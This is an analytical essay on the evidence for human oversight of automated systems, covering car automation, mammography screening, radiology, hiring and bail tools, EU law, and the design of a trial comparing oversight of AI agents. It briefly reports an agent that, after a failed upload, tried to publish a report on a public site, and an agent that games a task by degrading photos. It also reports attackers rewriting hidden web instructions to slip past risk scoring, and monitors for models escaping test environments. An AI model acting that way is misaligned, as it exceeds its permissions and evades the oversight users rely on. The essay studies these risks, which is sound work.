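The harder comparison, against the stronger partner working alone, favors that partner because researchers identify it after seeing the results. A hospital or software company may not know in advance which partner will be stronger. Most of these experiments also measured average accuracy or quality. An overseer who makes a few extra mistakes on ordinary cases but prevents one disaster would score poorly on that measure but could still be worth having.

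Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, object that most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn. People typically worked through about 30 cases in a single session, without practice and without being told the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback. In those conditions, the person and AI together tended to do slightly better than the stronger of the two alone (0.12), and in the rest slightly worse (−0.17). The gap was widest when the AI also explained its answers, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. Explanations may help mainly when people can find out whether they were any good.

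That is plausible, and it fits the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which programmers fixed more of an agent's silent defects after seeing how their earlier tasks had turned out. But none of the experiments in the reanalysis randomly assigned people to get feedback. The experiments that gave feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways, and Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

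Most of the 2024 data came from older systems that classify or predict. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. By October 2026 it covered 420 papers, almost none of them in the original set. As before, the pair beat the person alone, by 0.53, and fell short of the better partner, by 0.35. The 0.35 figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself, and it shrinks to 0.20 without eight outliers. Pairs that divided the work did better than pairs that didn't, this time by a statistically significant margin, though that comparison wasn't randomised either.

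### Drivers who supervise a car

Driving provides evidence from real roads, where mistakes can kill people. In a car with partial automation, such as Ford's BlueCruise or Tesla's Autopilot, software steers and controls the speed. The driver is a human on the loop, who watches and takes over if the software fails.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes from early 2024. In each, a Ford in hands-free mode hit a stationary car at night at more than 70 mph, and neither the driver nor the car braked or steered before impact. The crashes killed three people. Both times, the driver of the vehicle ahead had swerved around the stationary car moments earlier, so an attentive driver could avoid it. The Ford driver in San Antonio was distracted by the car's infotainment screen. The Philadelphia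 driver was impaired and speeding, and had probably been using a phone.

Both cars had a camera to check that the driver was watching the road. In San Antonio, each brief glance ahead reset the timer for the distraction alert, so the driver could spend most of the time looking elsewhere. The system also couldn't tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held up in the same direction. Clicking "approve" on a permission prompt without reading it defeats its purpose in much the same way.

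The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, found the same problem on a larger scale when it investigated Tesla's Autopilot. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 109 crashes in which a Tesla hit something in its path and investigators could tell how long the hazard had been visible. An attentive driver could have seen the hazard for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those 59. Among 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact. They had all satisfied the attention checks that Tesla used at the time. NHTSA concluded that there was a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

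Drivers can also intervene without meaning to. In 55 other crashes, the driver appeared to have switched off the automatic steering by accident, usually by turning the wheel slightly, while the car kept controlling its speed. Of these crashes, 43 happened less than five seconds later. A deliberate takeover doesn't guarantee safety either. In July 2026, investigators established that the driver in one fatal crash had overridden the software, according to *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026).

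The 82% covers only crashes that NHTSA investigated, so it doesn't measure how often drivers miss hazards. When a driver spots a hazard that the software has missed and brakes in time, there is no crash to investigate. Estimating how often drivers catch such hazards would require a count of these cases, which nobody has.

A better test compares similar cars with and without partial automation. The NTSB cites a 2024 study of certain Nissan and BMW models by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Cars with partial automation crashed about as often as those with only warnings and emergency braking, and the institute concluded that partial automation is a convenience, not a safety feature. Automatic emergency braking, by contrast, does reduce crashes. There is therefore good evidence that having a machine back up a human driver improves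 safety, but much less evidence for the reverse arrangement.

*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026), published in November, describes further deaths in crashes where Tesla's software was recorded as engaged. Redactions in the federal records make it hard to establish what the drivers were doing.

### Taxis without a driver

Waymo's taxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. The most useful independent figures come from IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers counted 64 crashes serious enough that an ordinary driver would probably have reported them to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places, and 81% fewer injury crashes. Its crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate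 in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where it had driven relatively little.

In Waymo's own analysis of 270 million miles through June 2026, the rate of injury crashes was 82% below the human rate, and the rate of crashes with serious injuries was 95% below it.

Comparing these figures with the Tesla and Ford crashes can't show that cars are safer without a supervising human, because almost everything else about the cars differs too.

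Waymo compares its taxis with people driving on surface streets, while both Ford crashes happened on interstate highways. Earlier research summarised in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) found that Waymo's largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and interstates have no ordinary intersections.

Crash reporting differs even more. Manufacturers of partially automated cars must report certain crashes to NHTSA but not the distance driven with the system on, so nobody outside the companies can calculate a crash rate. The crash counts are also unreliable. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, while nine other manufacturers reported fewer than ten each. The NTSB attributes much of this gap to how the companies learn about crashes. Tesla's cars usually transmit the information automatically, whereas Ford learned of the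 San Antonio crash from an online forum nearly two weeks later. The counts for driverless cars include many minor incidents, because until 2025 operators had to report even a scraped undercarriage. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, the IIHS researchers judged that only 22% would normally have been reported to the police.

Tesla publishes its own safety comparisons, and its executives have described its Full Self-Driving software as ten times safer than a human driver. Two American senators described flaws in these comparisons in a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026). Tesla compared crashes that set off airbags in its own cars with a broader class of crashes among other vehicles, and compared its fairly new cars with the much older national fleet. It also counted a crash against the software only if the software had been on within the last five seconds,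 while NHTSA uses 30. Tesla would therefore count a driver who took over from a failing system six seconds before impact as having crashed without the software. This matters for any study of oversight because the shorter window leaves the hardest interventions out of the software's crash count.

The age of the cars explains little of Waymo's advantage. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars.

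The effect of the technology is harder to separate from the effect of the driver. Waymo can remove the driver because its system handles far more situations than BlueCruise does. The ideal experiment would run the same Waymo software on the same streets with and without a trained person at the wheel. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) came closest by comparing crashes per mile within San Francisco. Test cars with a safety driver crashed about as often as Uber drivers. Driverless Waymos crashed less often, and driverless cars from Cruise crashed more often.

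One driverless fleet did better than the supervised cars and the other did worse, which suggests that having a human supervisor was not what mattered most. But the supervised group mixed several companies and came mostly from an earlier period, when the software was less mature, and Chen and Shladover warn that their samples were too small for firm conclusions. They also note that remote staff monitor driverless cars, so these have some human oversight too.

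### A screening trial with fewer human readings

Medicine, unlike driving, has a large randomised trial. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms, the X-rays used to look for breast cancer. In one group, two radiologists read every scan, as is standard. In the other, according to Lund University, software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each scan a risk score that determined whether one or two of them would read it. Radiologists made the decisions in both groups.

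The most recent results concern interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and that appear between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) measured these in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* because nobody knew how AI affected them.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
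|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening catches, and a specificity of 98.5% means that 1.5% of healthy women had a false alarm. Earlier results from the same trial, summarised in ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), showed that radiologists did 44% less reading in the AI-supported group and that screening found 29% more cancers there. If every scan in the ordinary group was read twice, a 44% cut means that about one scan in eight in the AI-supported group had a second reader.

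The gain in safety is less certain than the saving in work. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates reported by HealthDay (2026) correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI-supported reading and 93 without it. The ratio is 0.88, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.65 to 1.18, so AI-supported reading may have missed fewer cancers or slightly more. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was not appreciably worse, and it did.

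The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), according to epocrates, but it came mostly from finding more cancers, about 338 against 262, and only a little from missing fewer. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it rises if screening finds more slow-growing cancers that would never have caused symptoms, even if no woman is better off. The trial also found fewer aggressive and advanced interval cancers, which is encouraging because those are the most important to catch.

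MASAI shows that a well-run screening programme can use one radiologist instead of two for most cases without losing safety, if software correctly picks the cases that still need two. The trial didn't test the software alone or two radiologists who both had its help, so it can't show how much the remaining human readings contribute.

### Radiologists who gained nothing from a good AI

In another experiment, Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and colleagues had more than 225 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without predictions from an AI trained on about a quarter of a million images. Moehring explains the results in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2025). The AI alone was more accurate than about three-quarters of the radiologists, so most would have improved by copying it. When they saw its predictions, they moved their assessments towards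 them, but their average accuracy didn't change.

The average combines two opposite effects. Seeing the AI's prediction made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident, especially when it was confident that a patient was healthy, and less accurate when it was unsure.

According to Moehring, the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and also treated it as an independent second opinion, although it was based on the same image they had read. Suppose a shadow on an X-ray leads a radiologist to put the odds of pneumonia at 4 to 1, or 80%, and the AI also predicts 80%. If the two had separate evidence and started from even odds, the combined odds would be 16 to 1, or 94%. If the AI's prediction was based on the same shadow, it adds no evidence, and the probability should stay at 80%. An overseer who feels surer of an agent's action after reading the agent's explanation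 may also be counting the same evidence twice.

In a companion study, Moehring and colleagues gave human fact-checkers an AI's score for how likely a statement was to be true. The fact-checkers sometimes overruled the AI even when it was 95% sure, and they did worse than the AI alone on the statements where it was most confident. In this study, the main cause was overconfidence in their own knowledge. Both groups relied on the AI too little, the opposite of the automation bias in Skitka's flight simulator study, so making people more sceptical of it could have worsened their results.

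AI helped in the Swedish trial, MASAI, but not in Agarwal's study, probably mainly because it was used differently. Agarwal's radiologists received a probability and had to decide how much weight to give it, which people do badly. In MASAI, the risk score also determined how many people would read the scan, so that part of the benefit didn't depend on anyone weighing probabilities well. The marks on the image showed radiologists something they could look at and judge. In the study of compromised agents by Li, Dai and colleagues, alerts also worked best when the user could quickly check the problem.

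The comparisons differed too. MASAI tested whether one or two radiologists with AI could replace two without it, while Agarwal and colleagues compared the same kind of individual assessment with and without AI. MASAI's radiologists were also screening large numbers of mostly healthy women for one disease. Neither study varied these features separately, so we can't tell how much each mattered.

### Hiring, lending and bail

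In public administration, people often defend automated advice by saying that an official makes the final decision and can correct an unfair recommendation. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany who had experience in human resources or banking (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Participants made hiring or lending decisions, some with recommendations from an AI that discriminated between applicants and others with recommendations from an AI that the researchers had programmed to be fair.

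The overseers were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Decisions made with the fair AI showed less gender bias, but the participants' own prejudices still affected those decisions. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and many wanted guidance on when to overrule the AI.

This failure is partly due to the task itself, because discrimination is a pattern across many decisions. A rejected applicant may have a weaker record than the one who got the job, and a reviewer can't tell from that one file that the AI has been marking women down. An auditor who compared hundreds of recommendations could find the bias easily. Choosing a fairer system reduced discrimination more here than asking a person to correct an unfair one.

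American courts use risk scores when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. For *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen asked online participants to estimate how likely defendants were to be arrested or miss a court date if released. Participants who saw the algorithm's score still predicted less accurately than the algorithm, and they couldn't tell how accurate their own predictions or the algorithm's had been. They also let the score raise their estimates more for Black defendants and lower them more for white defendants, so a score can lead to unequal treatment that isn't in the score itself.

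In their later experiment, *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), 2,140 participants made the decisions as well as the predictions. Seeing a risk score made people give more weight to risk relative to other considerations, such as a defendant's liberty or an applicant's need for a loan. This shift increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9% in the bail cases and reduced government aid by 8.3% in the loan cases. The advice changed what people tried to achieve, much as Herdağdelen and colleagues' agent changed which measure of farm productivity the statisticians preferred.

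Green and Chen's participants were all laypeople, whereas a judge has training, experience and a defendant in the room. Training may not solve the problem, though, since the Joint Research Centre found no sign that the professionals in its study resisted the biased system.

### What carries over to agents

In the 2024 meta-analysis, adding a person helped when the person was the better judge, and this probably carries over to agents. For generative AI, however, Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 update found no clear gain over the person alone where the person was the stronger partner. But a pair that only matches the stronger person still does better than the AI alone. Anthropic's testers were much worse than the automated reviewer at recognising dangerous commands. A company could therefore prompt users only on questions where they know something the system doesn't, such as whether they want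 an aisle seat.

The decline in attention seen in drivers should also occur in people who watch an agent work and are supposed to interrupt it. It matters less for permission prompts, because a prompt waits for an answer, whereas a driver who looks away for five seconds can miss the chance to act. This is some reason to prefer permission prompts to monitoring for actions that nobody can undo.

The effect sizes don't carry over to agents, because most of these studies involve one complete judgement about one case, while an agent's task may have dozens of steps. If each of 50 steps independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, only 61% of tasks will be free of harm without a check. A reviewer who catches 80% of the harmful steps raises that to 90%, and one who catches 13.6% raises it to 65%. Even the better reviewer misses a harmful step in about one task in ten, although this happens at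 only one step in 500. An agent's reviewer may also face steps that are harmless individually but harmful in combination, which is more like the discrimination problem than like reading a mammogram.

Radiologists spend years learning to read images, and Moehring found that they gave their own observations about the right weight. Few people who use an agent to tidy their files have comparable practice at reading commands, so results from professionals probably overstate how well users would do on technical questions. Users are the experts on their own preferences, however, and medicine has no parallel to this, because whether a patient has cancer doesn't depend on what the radiologist wants.

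MASAI's method of sending the riskiest cases to more people is the most attractive one to copy, but it is also the hardest to copy safely because it depends on knowing how often the software is wrong about the cases it calls safe. Staff in a screening programme can learn this within about two years, because missed cancers eventually cause symptoms and doctors record them. If an AI agent leaks a password, the leak may never be traced to the agent, and developers replace their models so often that an error rate measured on one version may not hold for the next. Attackers can also adapt to the software, which tumours don't do. Somebody who hides malicious instructions in a web page can keep rewriting them until the agent's request gets a low risk score and no person ever sees it.

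## What laws and company rules ask of overseers

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law with stricter rules for riskier systems, requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include software that ranks job applicants, assesses people's credit or identifies strangers by their faces. Most of the agents discussed so far fall outside this category. An agent that books a shuttle seat isn't high-risk, though the same agent probably would be if an employer used it to screen applicants.

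### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Article 14*, as it stood after an amendment in July 2026, requires the company that develops a high-risk system (the provider) to design it so that people can "effectively" oversee it during use. A provider of hiring software, for example, must enable a recruiter to understand what the software can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its rankings, overrule them, and stop the software safely. How much of this the provider must do depends on the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The recruiter doesn't have to approve every ranking, so a human on the loop could be enough.

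The rule is stricter for systems that use faces or other physical traits to identify people at a distance. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But both may make the same mistake if they are looking at the same blurred photograph. Policing, migration, border control and asylum are among the most likely uses of these systems, and the requirement doesn't apply to them where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

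Article 14 names automation bias and requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely too much on the system. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether the law should require only awareness instead of regulating the bias directly. They also point out that the duty falls mainly on providers, although the bias depends partly on working conditions that providers don't control. Skitka's flight-task experiments give their doubts some support, since explaining the computer's possible errors in advance only partly helped.

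Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, the organisation that uses the system (the deployer) must also choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, according to the compliance guide *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a minimum time for each case or a maximum caseload, though such limits may matter as much as training. In Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), the policy researcher Ben Green mentions overseers on tight schedules with many cases to review.

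Article 14 also doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, or tell providers to measure that share. A regulator could read "effectively" as requiring evidence that overseers stop errors, but could also accept a working stop button and a training course. One expert complained in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people treat human oversight as "a panacea". Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that will accompany the Act to refer to current research on automation bias, which would make it harder to argue that a stop button and training are enough.

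These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and a year later for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts. The 2026 amendment delayed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. So nobody can say from experience whether the rule improves oversight, and the Article, like most legislation, cites no studies.

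### The older rule on automated decisions

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has also given people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not cover decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

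| | AI Act, Article 14 | GDPR, Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | High-risk AI systems | Significant decisions made by a machine alone |
| Main purpose | Reducing risks to health, safety and rights | Protecting the person whom the decision affects |
| What the human does | Monitors, interprets, overrules and stops the system | Takes part in the decision, or reconsiders it on request |
| Start date | December 2027 or August 2028 | May 2018 |

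The word "solely" creates a loophole. A bank could have its software reject loan applications and pay an employee to click "confirm" on each one. European data-protection authorities have tried to close the loophole with guidance that human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed it further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, ruling that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

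Enforcing this requires a way to tell a meaningful review from a token one. The share of recommendations the employee overrules isn't enough to tell them apart, for the same reason that Claude Code's 97% approval rate isn't.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Green (2021), who ran the bail and loan experiments with Chen, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that such rules are based on a false assumption about people. Green examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some require that officials be free to ignore an algorithm, and some require "meaningful" human involvement.

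He finds two flaws in these policies. The first is that people can't do what the policies require of them. An agency can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by adding an official who changes almost nothing. Officials with discretion often overrule the algorithm when it is right and follow it when it is wrong, and explanations of the algorithm's output don't reliably help. The later European experiment on hiring and lending fits this argument, because experienced professionals followed a discriminatory system as readily as a fair one.

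The second flaw follows from the first. An oversight policy allows an agency to use an algorithm that is too inaccurate or unfair to make decisions by itself, as long as an official has the final say. If the official can't correct the algorithm's errors, people suffer the same harm as they would without oversight, but the agency can now claim to have a safeguard and the vendor can claim that its product only gave advice.

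The Wisconsin Supreme Court applied this reasoning in a 2016 ruling. Eric Loomis had challenged his prison sentence because the judge had seen a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending whose maker kept its workings secret. The court allowed such scores, partly because judges could weigh them against other information and didn't have to follow them. It also required written warnings about the tool's limitations. Green and Chen later found that risk scores make laypeople give more weight to risk, which suggests that judges' discretion may protect defendants less than the court hoped.

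The first flaw is overstated as a general claim about what people can do. Vaccaro and colleagues found that adding a person improved results when the person was a better judge than the AI, and Sweden's breast-screening programme worked well with human readers. Green's proposal is consistent with these results, because he wants agencies to show that oversight works before they rely on it.

Under this proposal, an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm and provide empirical evidence for any human oversight it planned. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval. For example, a city that wanted software to rank reports of child neglect might have to test whether its caseworkers notice when the software wrongly ranks a serious report as minor. If they don't, the city would have to find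 a better algorithm, use a different safeguard or go without an algorithm. Green calls this institutional oversight because the main check is on the agency's decision to use the system, not on each output.

Officials working without an algorithm rarely have to pass such a test, so a city could reject software that misses 10% of serious reports and keep a manual process that misses 20%. The evidence should therefore include how well the agency does now. Small agencies may be unable to run good experiments, though they could share results when they buy the same product for the same purpose.

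### Reasons for oversight besides catching errors

Another reply to Green is that a low catch rate doesn't settle the matter, because people want a human involved for reasons besides catching errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price distinguish nine roles a human may have in an automated system, including correcting errors, preserving the dignity of the people affected and bearing responsibility for the outcome.

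The argument from dignity is that a person who loses their benefits or their liberty deserves to have another person consider their case, even if software would reach the same answer. Experiments on accuracy can't refute this. But an official who confirms the result without opening the file hasn't considered the case, so that kind of review doesn't respect the person's dignity or make the system safer.

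A more practical advantage of appeals is that they are more likely to catch errors the software missed. A caseworker approving a recommendation usually has the same information as the software. Someone hearing an appeal also has the affected person's account, which might reveal that the income in the file is two years out of date. But appeals help only people who know they can appeal and have the time to do so, and a rejected applicant can rarely tell that the software has been marking down everyone like them.

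Both arguments are good reasons to give people a hearing, but they don't justify letting an agency use an inaccurate system just because an official approves its outputs, which is the practice Green criticizes.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

One problem with the argument from responsibility is that the person blamed may have had little control over what happened. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compares the human in an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. Just as the crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the impact, the nearest human operator protects the technology and the company behind it by absorbing the blame.

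One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel suggested it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Operators made the accident worse by cutting emergency cooling water, and they took much of the blame for acting on what the panel showed.

Other cases are less clear-cut. In 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Arizona killed a pedestrian while the safety driver was looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She could probably have prevented the death by watching the road. But people predictably become inattentive when they monitor automation, and federal investigators criticised Uber for doing too little about this and for supervising its drivers poorly.

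The same distinction applies to permission prompts. When 86% of professional testers approve a clearly dangerous command, one more approval shows little about the person who gave it. A fair investigator would ask whether a typical person with the same screen, workload and training would have refused. If not, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever designed the arrangement. The AI Act partly reflects this by placing its oversight duties on providers and deployers rather than on the employee they assign to oversee the system, but it doesn't stop an employer from blaming that employee.

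### Oversight that depends on the action

By 2026, many AI developers and safety researchers had stopped recommending human approval for everything an agent does. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues) is a non-binding set of research priorities that more than 100 contributors from 13 countries agreed on. Its companion report on agents, a good guide to current thinking, argues that on longer and more complex tasks "it becomes impossible for humans to approve each action".

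Bengio and colleagues instead recommend that people make the decisions at certain points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. At other points, people can monitor the agent, review its actions in batches or use another AI to help. Developers can relax the approval requirements as the agent proves reliable. A company might begin by approving every payment an agent makes, later approve only those above $500, and eventually check the smaller ones once a week.

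Singapore's government framework for AI agents lists four situations that call for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour by the agent, and limits that the user has set. Requiring approval for unusual behaviour would catch some cases that a list of dangerous actions misses, such as an agent suddenly opening hundreds of harmless files.

The companion report also divides up responsibility. Developers should build ways to pause, redirect and stop the agent, and make sure the agent can't tamper with them. Deployers should decide when to use these controls, and whoever controls the computer environment should reverse the agent's effects where necessary. This division requires much less of the individual user than a stream of permission prompts, and exposes them to less blame.

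Most of the evidence that Bengio and colleagues cite for this shift comes from AI companies. Anthropic and Perplexity told the US government that approval fatigue is a core weakness of permission prompts, and Microsoft argued for sending people only uncertain or high-impact actions. Google DeepMind researchers expect attackers to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, published a month after the report, supports the same conclusion. This evidence suggests that constant approval fails, but it doesn't show that graded oversight works, and the companies benefit commercially from fewer interruptions. Bengio and colleagues call for more research on how oversight changes once people use agents in real work.

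To earn autonomy through good behavior, an agent needs a long record. If it takes n actions and none is harmful, the true rate of harmful actions could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). Showing that fewer than one action in 10,000 is harmful therefore takes about 30,000 harmless actions in a row, assuming reviewers notice every harmful one. If they notice only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, it takes about 220,000 actions with no harmful action noticed.

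A careless reviewer therefore makes an agent look reliable, and the agent then gets less review. Developers could correct for this by planting failures and measuring how many the reviewers catch before trusting the agent's record. Even then, it would make sense to keep requiring approval for irreversible actions, because an agent that fails only once in 10,000 actions could still delete a hospital's records.

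### Rules for the model itself

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, released as a draft for public consultation in September 2026, places duties on the model as well as the people around it. The 37-page document is meant to guide the development of Microsoft's models from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, calls it a constitution of sorts for those models (Reuters, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026).

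Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task if the only way to complete it is to work around the rules. For example, a user might ask an agent to free up disk space but refuse to let it delete a folder of old photographs. An agent that put the task first might compress the photographs so heavily that they lost most of their quality. Under the draft code, the agent should leave the photographs alone and report that it couldn't free enough space.

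This priority leaves some useful work undone, as when Operator stopped on five of the manipulative websites without finishing its tasks. The best argument for accepting that loss comes from Milli and colleagues, who found that a robot with a poor model of its owner can do worse by using its own judgement than by always obeying. Their evidence comes from simulations, though. Microsoft also published its draft code before using it in training, so there were no results to show whether models trained on it would follow it under pressure to finish a task.

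Even a model that follows the code perfectly will carry out a harmful action if its overseer approves it. The rule against workarounds may do more good when software rather than a person blocks the action. Fatigue doesn't affect a spending cap or a website block as it does a human overseer, but these limits protect the user only if the agent doesn't look for another way to pay or reach the site.

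## What a convincing comparison would look like

Green wants government agencies to show that human oversight works before they rely on it. For AI agents, this would require an experiment in which people use the same agent under different kinds of oversight while researchers measure the damage. Anthropic, Yan, and Tang and colleagues each ran part of such an experiment, but none of them compared all the main kinds of oversight, and all of them fixed the agent's behaviour in advance.

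Using a live agent matters because the agent can react to obstacles. Anthropic describes a case among its own staff in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but automated review stopped it. An agent might react similarly when a reviewer refuses an action, so a check could prevent one harmful action and lead to a worse one. An experiment that uses a script or a recording instead of a live agent can't detect this.

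### Five arrangements

Suppose several companies let their staff use an agent for four weeks of ordinary work, and researchers assign each person at random to one of five arrangements:

- **No check:** every action runs.
- **Action approval:** the person allows or refuses each action that could change something.
- **Plan approval:** the person accepts a plan, and the agent carries it out without asking again.
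- **Automated review:** a second model decides whether each action may run.
- **Automated review with a person:** the second model flags suspicious actions, and the person decides about those.

Everyone uses the same version of the same model, with access to the same kinds of files, accounts and websites. People doing their own work will have different tasks, but random assignment makes the mix of tasks similar across groups on average, and the researchers can add a few tasks that everybody does. Random assignment also removes the main doubt about Anthropic's figures from real sessions, where users chose their own mode.

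The researchers should assign each person to one type of check for the whole trial, because someone who gets used to clicking "approve" in one session will carry the habit into the next. Because the trial fixes the agent's permissions, it would miss any damage that results if managers who trust approval prompts give an agent wider access than they otherwise would. A later trial could let people choose the agent's access after learning which check they will have.

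Each comparison answers a different question:

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Action approval against no check | What people prevent when nothing else protects them |
| Automated review against no check | What the second model prevents |
| Action approval against automated review | Whether the model can replace the person |
| Plan approval against action approval | Whether people's attention does more good before the agent starts |
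| Automated review with a person against automated review alone | What the person adds to the model |

The comparison in the last row is the hardest to set up fairly. A person who sees only flagged actions can confirm or reverse a block but can't catch anything the model missed. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, and the model flags 9 of the harmful ones and 40 of the harmless ones. If the person releases 36 of the 40 harmless actions and 4 of the 9 harmful ones, the number of harmful actions that run rises from 1 to 5. Ignoring the person's time, the review is worthwhile only if letting a harmful action run is less than nine times as bad as blocking a harmless one.

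A person could still make the system safer if their presence let the developer use a stricter setting. The quick first judgement in Anthropic's system missed less overreach than the full system, but it blocked about twenty times as many harmless actions. That might be tolerable if a person sorted out the false alarms, but they would have to review about 850 harmless actions in every 10,000, which could bring back approval fatigue. The researchers would have to choose the setting before the comparison, and ideally test a strict one as well.

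Developers sometimes give the person a different job. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for models trying to escape a testing environment. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human, so a careless click can't let the action through. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of automated monitoring, with people responding to what the monitors find. A trial that combines automated review with a person should state which job the person has, because the results for one job may not hold for another.

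When the agent is working on a company's real data, every group, including the one with no check, would need backups and a hidden monitor that halts a catastrophic action just before it runs. The researchers would count that action as harm if the group's own check had let it through, or if the group had no check.

### What to count

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes a safety evaluation as a test of whether a model did the right thing given a specific input. A trial of human oversight has to measure whether the model and the person together did the right thing over a whole session.

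The main outcome should be harm weighted by severity. Anthropic graded harm from 0 to 10 in its analysis of real sessions. Overwriting a scratch file would score 0, deleting rows from a live database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10. This scale ranks harms well enough, but averaging the scores would treat the leak as less than one and a half times as bad as the deleted rows. It would be better to measure harm in money or hours of repair. If one group has twenty accidents that take five minutes each to fix and another has a single accident that takes 200 hours, counting accidents would make the second group look safer even though it did far more harm.

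A few enormous losses can dominate a weighted total, so the researchers should also report the share of sessions with harm above a set level. They should keep intent out of this measure. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) counted misbehaviour as severe if it was either flagrant or consequential, which makes sense for studying how models behave. But an agent that lies blatantly about a test and causes no damage hasn't done the kind of harm this trial measures.

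The people grading the harm shouldn't know which group a session came from, so somebody must first remove the prompts and refusals from the record. If a model helps with the grading, it should differ from the one doing the automated review, or the two may overlook the same harms.

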